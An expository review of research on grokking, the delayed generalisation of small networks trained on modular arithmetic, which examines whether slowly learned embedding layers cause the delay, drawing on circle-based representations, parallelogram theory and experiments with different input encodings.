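# Embedding layers and the timing of generalisation in grokking

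## What is grokking, and what does an embedding layer do?

Grokking is a training pattern in which some neural networks fit their training examples early, do badly on other examples for a long time, and then become good at those too. Researchers mostly study it on small arithmetic tasks, in which the network receives symbols standing for numbers and must pick the symbol for the answer. Such a network first turns each symbol into a vector (a list of numbers) by looking it up in a trainable table, the embedding matrix. AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* that this table is central to grokking. In their view, the table learns at a different pace from the weights after it, which may determine when accuracy on unseen examples rises.

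### A standard run

The term "grokking" comes from *Grokking* (2022), by Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on division modulo 97, using half of all possible equations. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy, meaning accuracy on the equations left out of training, took close to a million. They chose these settings to show how late generalisation can begin. More ordinary runs have shorter delays, and with enough training data the two accuracies rise roughly together.

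The usual test bed since then has been modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, give a typical example with *p* = 97. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on 20% of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs, using gradient descent with momentum. It passed 99% training accuracy at step 1,000 and 99% validation accuracy at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps.

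During the wait, validation accuracy sat at about 20%. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%, though Manir and Rupa describe the result as near chance. Symmetry probably explains the difference. Their network first adds the two embedding vectors, so it has to give 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 the same answer, and about a fifth of the held-out pairs appear in the training set in the opposite order. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that a similar network, at the same stage of training, correctly answered pairs it had trained on in the opposite order and failed on pairs that were new in both orders.

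The length of the delay also varies widely with the random starting weights. When Manir and Rupa repeated the run from other starting weights, they got delays of 20,000, 26,000 and 210,000 steps, and one network had still not generalised after 400,000. A comparison of two embeddings based on one run of each is therefore weak evidence of a difference between them.

### From symbols to an answer

AlquBoj and colleagues write the equation 3 + 2 = 0 (modulo 5) as five tokens, [3, 5, 2, 6, 0]. Tokens 0 to 4 stand for the numbers, token 5 for the operation and token 6 for the equals sign. The first four tokens are the input, and the last is the answer to predict. Renaming the tokens at random would leave the problem unchanged, so the network has to learn how the numbers relate from the training equations.

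The embedding matrix E has seven rows here, one per token, and *d* columns, where *d* is often 128 or more. The network copies out rows 3, 5, 2 and 6 and joins them end to end into one long vector *e*. It then multiplies *e* by the first weight matrix after the embedding, W, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a nonlinearity:

h = ReLU(W*e* + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a step like this, the layers together would amount to a single matrix multiplication, which cannot solve the task. A last matrix, the readout U, turns h into one score for each possible answer. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to 0, the right answer. An untrained network that spreads its probability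 evenly over five answers has a loss of about 1.61. The loss falls to 0.01 when the network assigns 99% probability to the right answer.

Some networks in this literature take one-hot inputs and have no separate embedding layer, but their first weight matrix is an embedding, as AlquBoj and colleagues acknowledge. A one-hot vector has a 1 in the position of the token and 0 everywhere else, so token 3 out of seven is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying this vector by E gives row 3 of E, because every other row is multiplied by zero. This is the same operation as looking up the row. A network would have no embedding only if it took in tokens such as 3 and 2 as quantities. Adding a separate embedding layer to a one-hot network gives it a second trainable matrix, W, directly after the first with no nonlinearity in between.

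### How the weights change

Training starts from random weights and adjusts all of them, E included, to lower the loss. For each weight θ, the gradient *g* is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. Gradient descent moves the weight a small distance in the other direction, and weight decay also shrinks it slightly towards zero at every step:

θ ← θ − η*g* − ηλθ

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, common settings in this field, decay removes 0.1% of a weight per step. A weight with no gradient would halve in about 700 steps. The whole network usually uses one learning rate, though an experimenter can give E its own.

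The gradient can come from all the training examples at once (full-batch training) or from a random subset at each step, called a batch. The choice matters more for E than for other weights because every equation contributes to the gradients of W and U, but only to the rows of E for the numbers it contains. For example, the equation 3 + 2 produces a gradient for rows 3 and 2 and none for rows 0, 1 and 4. If a token is absent from a batch, its row gets no gradient from the data at that step, and only weight decay and momentum from earlier steps can change it.

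That leftover motion comes from the optimiser. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running total in which older gradients fade. Adam, the most common optimiser in these experiments, keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient and a running average *v* of its squared gradient. Apart from small corrections, it moves the weight by −η*m*/√*v*. Dividing by √*v* makes the typical step about the same size whether the gradients are large or small, so an embedding with small gradients does not necessarily move slowly under Adam. AdamW is the version of Adam that subtracts the decay term separately, as in the formula above.

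Weight decay alone strongly affects the delay. In a four-layer network, Manir and Rupa measured a mean delay of 220,000 steps at λ = 0.0001 and about 25,000 at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.002 the network could no longer fit its training data. The useful range also depends on the optimiser. Their transformer, trained with AdamW, did best at λ = 5. An experiment on embeddings therefore has to hold weight decay and the optimiser fixed to show that the embedding changed the delay.

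### Numbers on a circle

After a network has generalised, its embedding is no longer random. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. They applied a Fourier transform to the embedding, which splits the pattern of entries across the numbers 0 to 112 into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies had a substantial amplitude, and the later layers made significant use of five of them.

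A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency together place the numbers on a circle. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and the frequency *k* is a whole number. With *p* = 5 and *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 2 sits at 144° and 3 at 216°. Their angles add up to 360°, a full turn, which is the position of 0. For 4 + 3, the angles 288° and 216° add up to 504°. Dropping a full turn leaves 144°, the position of 2. Dropping full turns gives the remainder after division by *p*, just as three hours after ten is one on a clock face.

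A network can add angles through a standard identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A matching identity holds for the sine. According to Nanda and colleagues, the middle layers compute these products, and the readout gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. For 3 + 2 modulo 5, the answer 0 scores 1, the answers 1 and 4 score 0.31, and the answers 2 and 3 score −0.81. With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so the margin is much smaller. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the margin, because the waves all peak together only at the correct answer.

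Researchers have disagreed about the step after the embedding. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that average the two vectors instead of multiplying them, a method they called the Pizza algorithm. The midpoint of 144° and 216° is at 180°, and doubling that angle gives 360°, which corresponds to the answer 0. This method struggles when two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction means little. The group thought that other transformers used the angle-adding method, which they called the Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined both kinds of network, including trained models that Zhong's group had published. They found that the first layer after attention worked with the sum of the two vectors in both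 kinds, and concluded that the pure Clock does not arise in practice. The dispute changes little for the embedding, because both methods start from numbers on circles.

The same pattern that an embedding learns also appears in the first weight matrix of a network with no separate embedding layer. In a two-layer network on one-hot inputs, He and colleagues found that the weights from the 23 number tokens into each hidden unit followed a cosine curve of a single frequency.

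The circular solution develops before validation accuracy improves. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues tested their network with everything but the five final frequencies removed from its output. This restricted version began to improve after about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), while the full network showed no gain on held-out pairs until about 9,400. The embedding became sharply more concentrated on a few frequencies only after that point, as validation accuracy rose. This timing is consistent with the embedding delaying generalisation. But the weights that map the hidden units to the answer scores became more concentrated in the same period, so the timing alone cannot show which of the two delayed the other.

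### Measuring the delay

The generalisation delay is the number of training steps between high training accuracy and high validation accuracy, but the threshold for "high" varies between studies. Manir and Rupa require 99% for both. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, require 99% for training but only 98% for validation, because some of their runs stayed just above 98% for many epochs and they did not want to count those as grokking. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) uses 100% for both. The choice of threshold can determine whether a run counts as having generalised. The standard run described above levelled off at 99.35% validation accuracy, so it would not have met the 100% threshold within its 400,000 steps.

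How a study scores training accuracy also matters. Song and Ye scored it with dropout active, which switches off random parts of the network during training. When they scored it with dropout off, their networks reached 99% on randomly labelled data 2 to 14 times sooner. They also measure time in epochs, each about ten steps when *p* = 97, and count even a one-epoch delay as grokking if every random seed shows a delay. This is a much weaker condition than requiring a delay of tens of thousands of steps.

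The delay can also be expressed as a ratio instead of a difference. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (Miller, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) divides the delay by the time taken to fit the training data, so that slow and fast tasks can be compared. It also fits an S-shaped curve to each accuracy and takes the time at the curve's midpoint, which is less sensitive to noise than a threshold near the top. When a model fits the training data very quickly, a small change in the fitting time can change the ratio a lot. Manir and Rupa report their standard run twice, once with the thresholds crossed at steps 1,000 and 33,000 and once at 2,000 and 34,000. The delay is 32,000 steps both times, but the ratio falls from 32 to 16.

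Accuracy can also make a gradual change look sudden. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) studied simple linear models and counted a prediction as correct once its error fell below a cut-off. The loss on new data fell smoothly throughout, and accuracy jumped late only because the error crossed the cut-off. These models are far simpler than a network with an embedding, so the result does not show that every jump is an artefact, but it is a good reason to look at the loss too. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) separates grokking in accuracy from grokking in loss, where the validation loss typically rises at first and falls much later.

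Most published plots put training steps on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. This shows early fitting and late generalisation on one plot, but it distorts both the size of the delay and the speed of the rise. Bringing generalisation forward from 1,000,000 steps to 500,000 moves the curve no further than bringing it forward from 1,000 to 500. In the original run by Power and colleagues, validation accuracy began to climb at around 100,000 steps and approached its peak near a million. That climb looks like a steep late jump on the logarithmic axis, but it would take up most of the plot on a linear one.

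## Why was slow learning of representations first suspected of causing the delay?

A few months after the first report of grokking, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues at MIT found that a transformer's embedding looked random while the network could answer only its training examples, and formed a circle by the time it generalised. They concluded in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) that a network generalises once its embeddings reflect the structure of the task. The later layers can fit the training data without that structure by learning the answer to each pair separately. If they do this quickly while the embeddings organise slowly, the network generalises long after it has fit the training data.

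The transformer added numbers modulo 53, using 256-dimensional embeddings. After 1,000 steps it had 100% training accuracy and 10% validation accuracy, and a plot of the two directions in which the embeddings varied most showed no pattern. After 20,000 steps both accuracies were 100% and the numbers formed a circle in the plot. The circle and the higher validation accuracy appeared together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, so the group built a simpler model in which they could calculate how the structure forms.

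### A model with addition built in

The simpler model learns ordinary addition, with no remainder, for the numbers 0 to 9. It looks up the embeddings of the two numbers, adds them, and passes the result to a decoder, the group's name for everything after the embedding:

output = Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ)

In most experiments each embedding is a single number. The order of the two inputs doesn't matter, so there are only 55 possible examples.

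The decoder receives only the total, so it must give the same answer to any two pairs whose embeddings add up to the same value. Liu and colleagues call this a parallelogram, because in two or more dimensions the four points are the corners of one:

Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ

For example, suppose the embeddings of 5, 6, 8 and 9 are 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8, and the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. The decoder learns to turn 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 into the answer 14. The embeddings of 5 and 9 also add up to 2.8, so the decoder also outputs 14 for this pair, which it never trained on. If the embedding of 9 were 0.3 instead, the total would be 1.3, and training on 6 + 8 would not help the decoder with 5 + 9.

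Training can also create parallelograms. Suppose the training set contains both 0 + 4 and 1 + 3, and the decoder never gives two different inputs the same output. It can then fit both examples only if E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃. Several such conditions together can fix the whole arrangement. In the group's example with the numbers 0 to 5, seven of the 21 possible pairs are enough to force the embeddings into even spacing along a line. (They count eight, but one pair appears twice in their list.)

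The representation quality index measures this structure as the share of all possible parallelograms that appear in the embeddings. Evenly spaced embeddings have an index of 1, and random ones almost always have 0. In one comparison using two-dimensional embeddings of 11 numbers, a network that had memorised its training data had an index of 0 and 10% validation accuracy, while one that had generalised had an index of 0.6 and 90% accuracy. With one-dimensional embeddings, the accuracy predicted from the parallelograms alone agreed well with that of the trained networks.

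### How long the structure takes to form

To estimate the time, Liu and colleagues replaced the network's real loss with an "effective loss" that depends only on the embeddings:

ℓ = (1/Z) × average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|², where Z = Σ|Eₖ|²

The average covers every two training pairs with the same answer, so the loss is zero when all of them form parallelograms. Without the division by Z, the embeddings could reduce the loss just by shrinking towards zero. The group assumed that the embeddings move steadily downhill on this loss, which is called gradient flow:

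dEᵢ/dt = −∂ℓ/∂Eᵢ

Z stays constant under this rule. Treating it as a fixed number gives a linear equation, dR/dt = −HR, in which R is the list of all the embeddings and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The solution is a sum of separate patterns, the eigenvectors of H, and each one fades in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. Two eigenvalues are always zero, because evenly spaced embeddings stay evenly spaced if they all shift or spread out. The next smallest, λ₃, belongs to the slowest departure from even spacing, so it determines the wait. This departure shrinks to about 37% of its size in

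1/(λ₃η) steps

where η is the learning rate of the embeddings. (A label on one of the group's graphs has half this value, which changes the predicted times but not the trend.) The group called λ₃ the "grokking rate". According to the formula, doubling the embedding's learning rate would halve the time, an idea close to the one that AlquBoj and colleagues tested in 2025.

The training set affects the time through λ₃. With the numbers 0 to 3, there are three possible conditions:

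- E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁
- E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂
- E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂

If the training set contains every pair and Z is 1, λ₃ is 4. Leaving out 2 + 2 removes the last condition and reduces λ₃ to 2.76, so the structure takes 45% longer to form. Leaving out 1 + 2 as well removes the second condition, so nothing ties the number 3 to the others, λ₃ is zero, and even spacing never forms.

For the numbers 0 to 9, the group calculated that λ₃ is usually zero when the training set contains less than about 40% of the pairs, or 22 of the 55. Above that fraction, it rises on average as the training set grows. In real training, the embeddings began to reach an index of 0.95 within 10,000 steps at about the same fraction, and they got there sooner with more data. This fits Power and colleagues' finding that larger training sets shorten the delay. However, the predicted times matched the measured ones only in their general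 trend.

### Fast and slow decoders

The effective loss predicts when structure will form, but it cannot predict the generalisation delay by itself because it leaves out the decoder, and therefore the moment when the network fits its training data. To study the delay, Liu and colleagues trained the simple model with many settings for up to 100,000 steps. They sorted the runs into four "phases", using 90% as the threshold for both accuracies.

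| Phase | Fits training data | Generalises | Steps between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

For addition, they used 45 pairs for training and 10 for validation, and applied no weight decay to the embeddings. They first varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder separately, each from 0.00001 to 0.01. Networks with a fast decoder and slow embeddings memorised the training pairs. The best results came when the embeddings learned faster than the decoder, though not too much faster. With fast embeddings and an extremely slow decoder, the networks generalised late because the decoder took so long to train.

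They then fixed the embedding's learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. When the decoder learned fast, the model memorised the training data if weight decay was low, and could not fit even the training data if it was high. Grokking occurred at settings between those that led to memorisation and those that led to comprehension, meaning prompt generalisation. Raising the decoder's learning rate could therefore delay generalisation, and raising it further could prevent generalisation within 100,000 steps. They found the same pattern when the model chose among answers instead of producing a vector, and when the task was to combine permutations of three objects. They suggested that grokking results from poorly tuned settings.

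These results support the idea that the relative speeds matter, but they do not show that the embedding causes the delay. In the second set of runs, the delay changed while the embedding's settings stayed the same. The transformer experiments have the same limitation. The group again fixed the embedding's learning rate at 0.001, and found that weight decay on the decoder made the network generalise considerably earlier. With enough dropout in the decoder, the network generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared. A decoder that memorises too easily would explain these results as well as an embedding that learns too slowly.

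A delay did not always require a fast decoder either. In the simple model, small batches with a slow decoder also produced grokking, while full batches at similar decoder speeds led to comprehension. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the group treated the last layer as the decoder and found memorisation when that layer had a low learning rate and little weight decay, the reverse of the pattern on the addition task. The comparison is loose, because the MNIST network had no embedding table, and the group had to cut the training set to 1,000 images and enlarge the starting weights to get any delay.

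### Weaknesses in the argument

The effective loss is most accurate when the decoder learns slowly, which is also when grokking is least likely. In their supplement, Liu and colleagues derived it for a linear decoder whose learning rate approaches zero. Such a decoder barely changes, so two totals with the same answer move towards each other at a steady rate. But their explanation of grokking concerns a decoder that learns quickly, and the rate then changes as the decoder does. When they tested decoder speed using the numbers 0 to 3, more parallelograms formed with the slower decoder. However, they also made the embeddings learn ten times faster in that run, so the test does not separate the two effects.

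The group acknowledged that the parallelogram measure is too strict for embeddings with many dimensions. With numbers evenly spaced in one dimension and random in 255 others, the measure would be close to zero, but the network could still generalise if the decoder ignored the random dimensions. In the permutation task, accuracy was higher than predicted from the parallelograms, which the group took as a sign that some other mechanism was also involved.

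Modular addition is a harder case for the measure. If the numbers 0 to 4 lie on a circle of radius 1, the embeddings of 2 and 3 add up to (−1.62, 0), and those of 1 and 4 add up to (0.62, 0). Both pairs of numbers sum to 0 modulo 5, but their embeddings do not form a parallelogram. When *p* is odd, no two different pairs of embeddings on the circle have the same sum, so a perfect circle would have an index of zero. The Pizza algorithm that Zhong and colleagues later found can still group such pairs, because their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Liu and colleagues had suggested taking the decoder into account when measuring distances, which could cover this case, but they did not develop the idea. Their formula for the waiting time therefore applies to ordinary addition but not directly to modular addition, the task in which most researchers study grokking.

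The transformer's embeddings also give only limited evidence that structure came first. The group found that the number of dimensions the embeddings effectively used rose until the network generalised and fell sharply only afterwards. When they plotted the untrained embeddings along the main directions of the final ones, much of the circle was already visible. Part of the delay may therefore come from removing unneeded dimensions, or teaching the decoder to ignore them, as well as from building the circle.

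### What later work kept and what it changed

Three members of the group, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, soon gave a different explanation for the delay in *Omnigrok* (2022). They argued that a network first fits its training data with weights that are too large, and generalises only after weight decay has slowly shrunk them. For the addition model, they derived a waiting time proportional to 1/(η_D γ), where η_D is the decoder's learning rate and γ is the weight decay. A faster decoder would thus shorten the wait, whereas the earlier experiments linked fast decoders to memorisation. The formula assumes that the embeddings and decoder have equal learning rates, so it does not show what happens when only one of them changes. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, holding the overall size of the weights constant at a slightly reduced level almost eliminated the delay.

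They still gave representations an important role. The decoder has to learn roughly *p* cases if the embeddings are well organised and roughly *p*² if they are random. They used this difference to explain why the delay is much more dramatic in arithmetic than in image recognition, where the raw pixels are already a fairly good representation.

Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, added a moving decoder to the theory. Two inputs that need the same output can get it in two ways: their embeddings can move together, or the decoder can become insensitive to the difference between them. Only the first creates useful structure. In their simplified model, the chance that the embeddings move together is

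(2/π) arctan(s√(η_E/2η_D))

where η_E and η_D are the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder, and *s* compares the decoder's typical starting strength with the starting distance between the embeddings. If *s* is 1, the chance is 39% with equal learning rates and 73% when the embeddings learn ten times faster. This is a prediction about whether structure forms, not how long it takes.

Baek and colleagues compared the prediction with networks that learned relations such as "greater than" among 30 items. In a caption, they describe the boundary between memorisation and generalisation as depending on the ratio of the two learning rates, as the formula implies, but in the main text they describe it as depending on their product. It is therefore unclear whether the experiment shows that the ratio matters.

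*Clustering and Alignment* (Musat, 2024) extended the theory to circles. Musat trained a similar model on addition modulo 17. The extended theory kept the attraction between pairs with the same answer, and added a repulsion between pairs with different answers and a force that lines up pairs with the same answer along a common direction. Simulated points moving under these forces formed the same circles and grids as the trained networks. In 100 simulations at each setting, no circles formed when the lining-up force was weak and 56 formed when it was strong. The forces account for the shapes, but Musat did not use them to predict the delay.

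Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, returned to the idea of a slow embedding but made weight decay the driving force. Musat argued that after a network has fit its training data, its weights change in whichever direction shrinks them fastest without raising the training loss. To isolate the embedding, Musat assumed that the later layer always adjusts immediately to the best values for the current embedding, the opposite of the nearly frozen decoder in the 2022 theory. Simulated training under this assumption reproduced both the delay and the circular embeddings. The paper assumes rather than shows that the embedding is slow, though *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the last layer typically becomes organised before the embedding settles.

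Slow embeddings cannot explain every case of delayed generalisation. Musat also trained a model with just two weights, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. It fit the example in about 10 steps, with weights near 0 and 2. Weight decay then took a few hundred steps to bring both weights close to 1, at which point the model could add any two numbers. This model has no embedding, and neither do the linear models that Levi and colleagues studied. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) similarly argues that theories based on learned representations cannot explain any grokking that occurs in Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models.

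## Does the delay depend on how the inputs are encoded?

If slow learning in the embedding causes the delay, a network without an embedding should generalise sooner. AlquBoj and colleagues trained a small network with and without an embedding on addition and multiplication modulo 97. Without an embedding, training and validation accuracy on addition rose together, whereas with one the network fit its training data first and generalised later. However, removing the embedding also gave the network information about the order of the numbers, which could explain the difference.

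### Numbers in place of tokens

The network had one hidden layer with ReLU and a readout that scored the 97 possible answers. With an embedding, it received four 128-dimensional vectors joined end to end. Without one, it received four plain numbers, such as (3, 97, 2, 98) for 3 + 2, where 97 stood for the operation and 98 for the equals sign.

| | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Without an embedding | Both accuracies rise together | Does not generalise |
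| With an embedding | Generalises after a delay | Generalises after a delay |

The group mention a delay only for multiplication when they discuss these runs, but in their introduction and plot caption they report one for addition too.

A network that receives 3 and 2 as quantities can add them directly. If s = *a* + *b*, the remainder after dividing by *p* is

t = s − *p* × [ReLU(s − *p* + 1) − ReLU(s − *p*)]

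The part in brackets is 0 when s is below *p* and 1 otherwise. For example, modulo 5, 4 + 3 gives s = 7, so the bracket is 3 − 2 = 1 and t is 2. The readout can give each answer *c* the score 2*c*t − *c*², which is highest when *c* equals t. Three hidden units are enough, however large *p* is. The trained network may have found a different solution, but the example shows how much of the problem the encoding solves in advance.

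Encoding the inputs as plain numbers helps much less with multiplication. As *b* runs from 0 to 96, the sum 50 + *b* passes a multiple of 97 once, while the product 50 × *b* does so 49 times, and the answer drops back towards zero each time. AlquBoj and colleagues attribute the failure to multiplication not being linearly separable, meaning that no set of linear scores could pick out the right answers. But addition modulo *p* is not linearly separable in this format either, so the number of drops is a better explanation.

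The comparison therefore changes both the trainable layer and the information in the input. Plain numeric inputs do not always prevent a delay, since Musat's two-weight model received them and still generalised late.

### Multiplication as addition under other names

Once arbitrary tokens replace the numbers, multiplication is almost the same task as addition. AlquBoj and colleagues pointed out that multiplying the numbers 1 to *p* − 1 modulo a prime *p* has the same structure as adding the numbers 0 to *p* − 2 modulo *p* − 1. The powers of 3 modulo 7 show why:

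| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 6. For example, 2 and 6 have exponents 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and the number with exponent 5 is 5. This is correct, because 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 leaves a remainder of 5. Every prime has at least one number whose powers cover the whole list in this way. (Not every number works, although the group wrote that any number except 1 would. The powers of 2 modulo 7 are only 1, 2 and 4.)

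Multiplication modulo 97 is thus addition modulo 96 with the numbers renamed, apart from the 193 pairs out of 9,409 that contain a zero. An embedding that starts with a random vector for each token has no information about the numbers' usual names, so the network faces nearly the same learning problem in both tasks. This fits the reports of a delay on both, and explains why the network without an embedding performed so differently on them. The usual order of the numbers is useful for addition, but for multiplication the useful order is by exponent. A network that received the exponents as plain numbers should learn multiplication about as easily as addition.

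Trained embeddings show the same relationship. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* that transformers trained on addition used a few frequencies, while those trained on multiplication used all of them about equally. The equivalence predicts this, because an embedding that follows a single wave when the numbers are ordered by exponent is spread evenly over all frequencies when the numbers are in their usual order.

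### Four ways to encode the same numbers

A better test keeps the layers the same and changes only the information in the input. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Let Me Grok for You*. They trained a three-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 113, using 25% of the pairs and four encodings. They kept the encodings fixed and scaled each vector to length 1. The Fourier encoding gave a number's position on seven circles, as a cosine and a sine for each. The GPT encoding came from text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors.

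| Encoding | Entries per number | What it contains | Result on addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 113 | Only which number it is | Grokking |
| GPT | 128 | General information about the number | Grokking |
| Binary | 7 | The number's binary digits | Gradual generalisation |
| Fourier | 14 | Positions on seven circles | Fits and generalises together |

None of these networks had a separate embedding layer, yet two grokked and two did not, so the information in the code seems to matter more than the extra layer. Fourier codes contain the circles that a network would otherwise have to learn. Binary codes contain information about size, since the first digit separates the numbers below 64 from the rest. As with plain numbers, the size information helped only with addition. On multiplication, the network with binary codes still generalised in a late, sharp jump.

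The length of the codes may also have affected the delay. The two encodings that led to grokking had 113 and 128 entries, and the other two had 7 and 14. If a code has at least as many entries as there are numbers, the first weight matrix can usually treat each number independently, which makes it easy to memorise pairs. A shorter code forces numbers to share weights. The delay remained when binary codes were used for multiplication, so a short code is not enough to remove it, but a random code with 14 entries would be a useful comparison for the Fourier result.

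Xu and colleagues tuned the size of the starting weights, the learning rate and the weight decay separately for each network, and kept the combination that reached 90% validation accuracy soonest. Earlier work had linked grokking to starting weights that are too large, so they wanted to know whether a better starting size would remove the delay. With one-hot inputs, the delay remained even at the best starting size, which was a fifth of the default.

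Because of the tuning, this compares the best run for each encoding, and those runs differ in more than their inputs. The Fourier network used ten times the learning rate and one-fiftieth the weight decay of the one-hot network. The binary and GPT networks used the same learning rate and weight decay, but their starting weights were 0.3 and 1.3 times the default size, respectively. The larger starting weights may have contributed to the delay with GPT codes, although the search also included runs with smaller ones, and none of those reached 90% sooner.

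The group also tested a more specific version of the idea about starting weights, which concerns the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs *x* and *x*′, the kernel is

K(*x*, *x*′) = ∇f(*x*) · ∇f(*x*′)

where ∇f(*x*) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to all of its weights. It measures how far a small training step on one example moves the output for the other. Networks with large starting weights can fit their training data while the kernel barely changes, which means that they learn no new features. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* explains grokking as a late departure from this state. If the encoding changed the delay in this way, the kernel should have changed at different times under the four codes. Xu and colleagues measured its change from one epoch to the next and found a similar course under all four.

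Their measurement was fairly coarse. They approximated the kernel by summing the scores for all 113 answers before taking the gradient, so the measurement could miss changes that raised one score and lowered another. Two kernels can also change by the same amount in different directions, only one of which helps with new examples. The result is evidence against the kernel as a complete explanation, but it does not show that the networks learned features in the same way.

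### Putting circles into the embedding

Fourier features help much less when they fill only part of a trainable embedding. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with 128-dimensional embeddings. In some runs, they initialised a few of the coordinates to cosines and sines at five frequencies that earlier work had found in trained networks. They trained for up to 50,000 epochs, checking validation accuracy every 200 epochs and recording when it first passed 95%.

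| Set-up | Runs that passed 95% | Mean epoch in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random embedding, weight decay | 2 of 10 | 44,100 |
| Fourier features, weight decay | 8 of 10 | 28,550 |
| Fourier features, no weight decay | 0 of 10 | – |
| Spherical, random embedding | 10 of 10 | 1,240 |
| Spherical, Fourier features | 10 of 10 | 720 |

The spherical set-up comes from *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026). It rescales the network's internal vector to length 1 after the embedding and after each later step, and does the same to each row of the readout. It also multiplies the answer scores by 10 and uses no weight decay.

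Fourier features made generalisation more likely and somewhat earlier, but the spherical changes had a far larger effect, even with a random embedding. Yildirim had also found that the features helped only slightly in the spherical set-up. Without weight decay, they reduced the mean time to generalise from 2,480 epochs to 2,100 at one learning rate and from 820 to 711 at another.

The choice of frequencies made little difference. Five randomly chosen sets gave means of 760 to 880 epochs. This is expected because every frequency places all the numbers on a complete circle when *p* is prime.

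The results probably differ from those of Xu and colleagues because of the rest of the embedding. Their Fourier codes were the whole input, whereas the five frequencies take up only ten of 128 coordinates. The other 118 start at random, so a network can still use them to tell pairs apart and memorise the answers. Much of this randomness survived training. After 50,000 epochs, all ten spherical networks with Fourier features had generalised, but the five chosen frequencies accounted for only about 15% of the variation in their embeddings, so early generalisation did not require the whole table to become organised.

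With the same set-up and frequencies, Hampton and colleagues got 10 successes out of 10 on multiplication modulo 113 and on addition modulo 97. They got only one on subtraction and none on addition modulo 59, where the training set was much smaller. The multiplication result suggests that the features were not the main reason for success, because waves over the usual order of the numbers should help little with multiplication. The group had no runs of these tasks without the features for comparison.

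### A trainable embedding without a delay

A network can also learn its embedding from scratch and generalise with hardly any delay, provided that the later weights cannot memorise. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, studied a network of this kind. It represents each number as a point on a circle in the complex plane, and its output is

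Σⱼ vⱼ(W₁ⱼ*x* + W₂ⱼ*y*)ᵏ

where *x* and *y* are the points for the two numbers, and *k* is a fixed whole number from 2 to 6. Multiplying two such points adds their angles, which is what modular addition requires. With *k* = 2, two hidden units can do this:

(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 4*xy*

The network's output can combine only *k* + 1 terms, such as *x*², *xy* and *y*² when *k* is 2, no matter how many hidden units it has. With seven or fewer terms, it cannot match an arbitrary list of several thousand answers, so it cannot memorise the training pairs individually. When the inputs were fixed points on the circle, the network either fit the training data and generalised almost immediately or could not fit the data at all.

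Kam and colleagues then replaced the fixed points with trainable tables that started at random positions. They tested 39 tasks modulo 97 at five values of *k*, and the networks solved all but one task. Of the 190 combinations the networks solved, 186 reached 99% training and validation accuracy less than 200 steps apart. None had a clear delay of more than 500 steps, compared with six when the tables started with the numbers evenly placed on the circle. At larger *k*, learning the table made both accuracies rise later, but still together. This supports the view that the delay requires later layers whose weights can fit the training data before the embedding has any useful structure.

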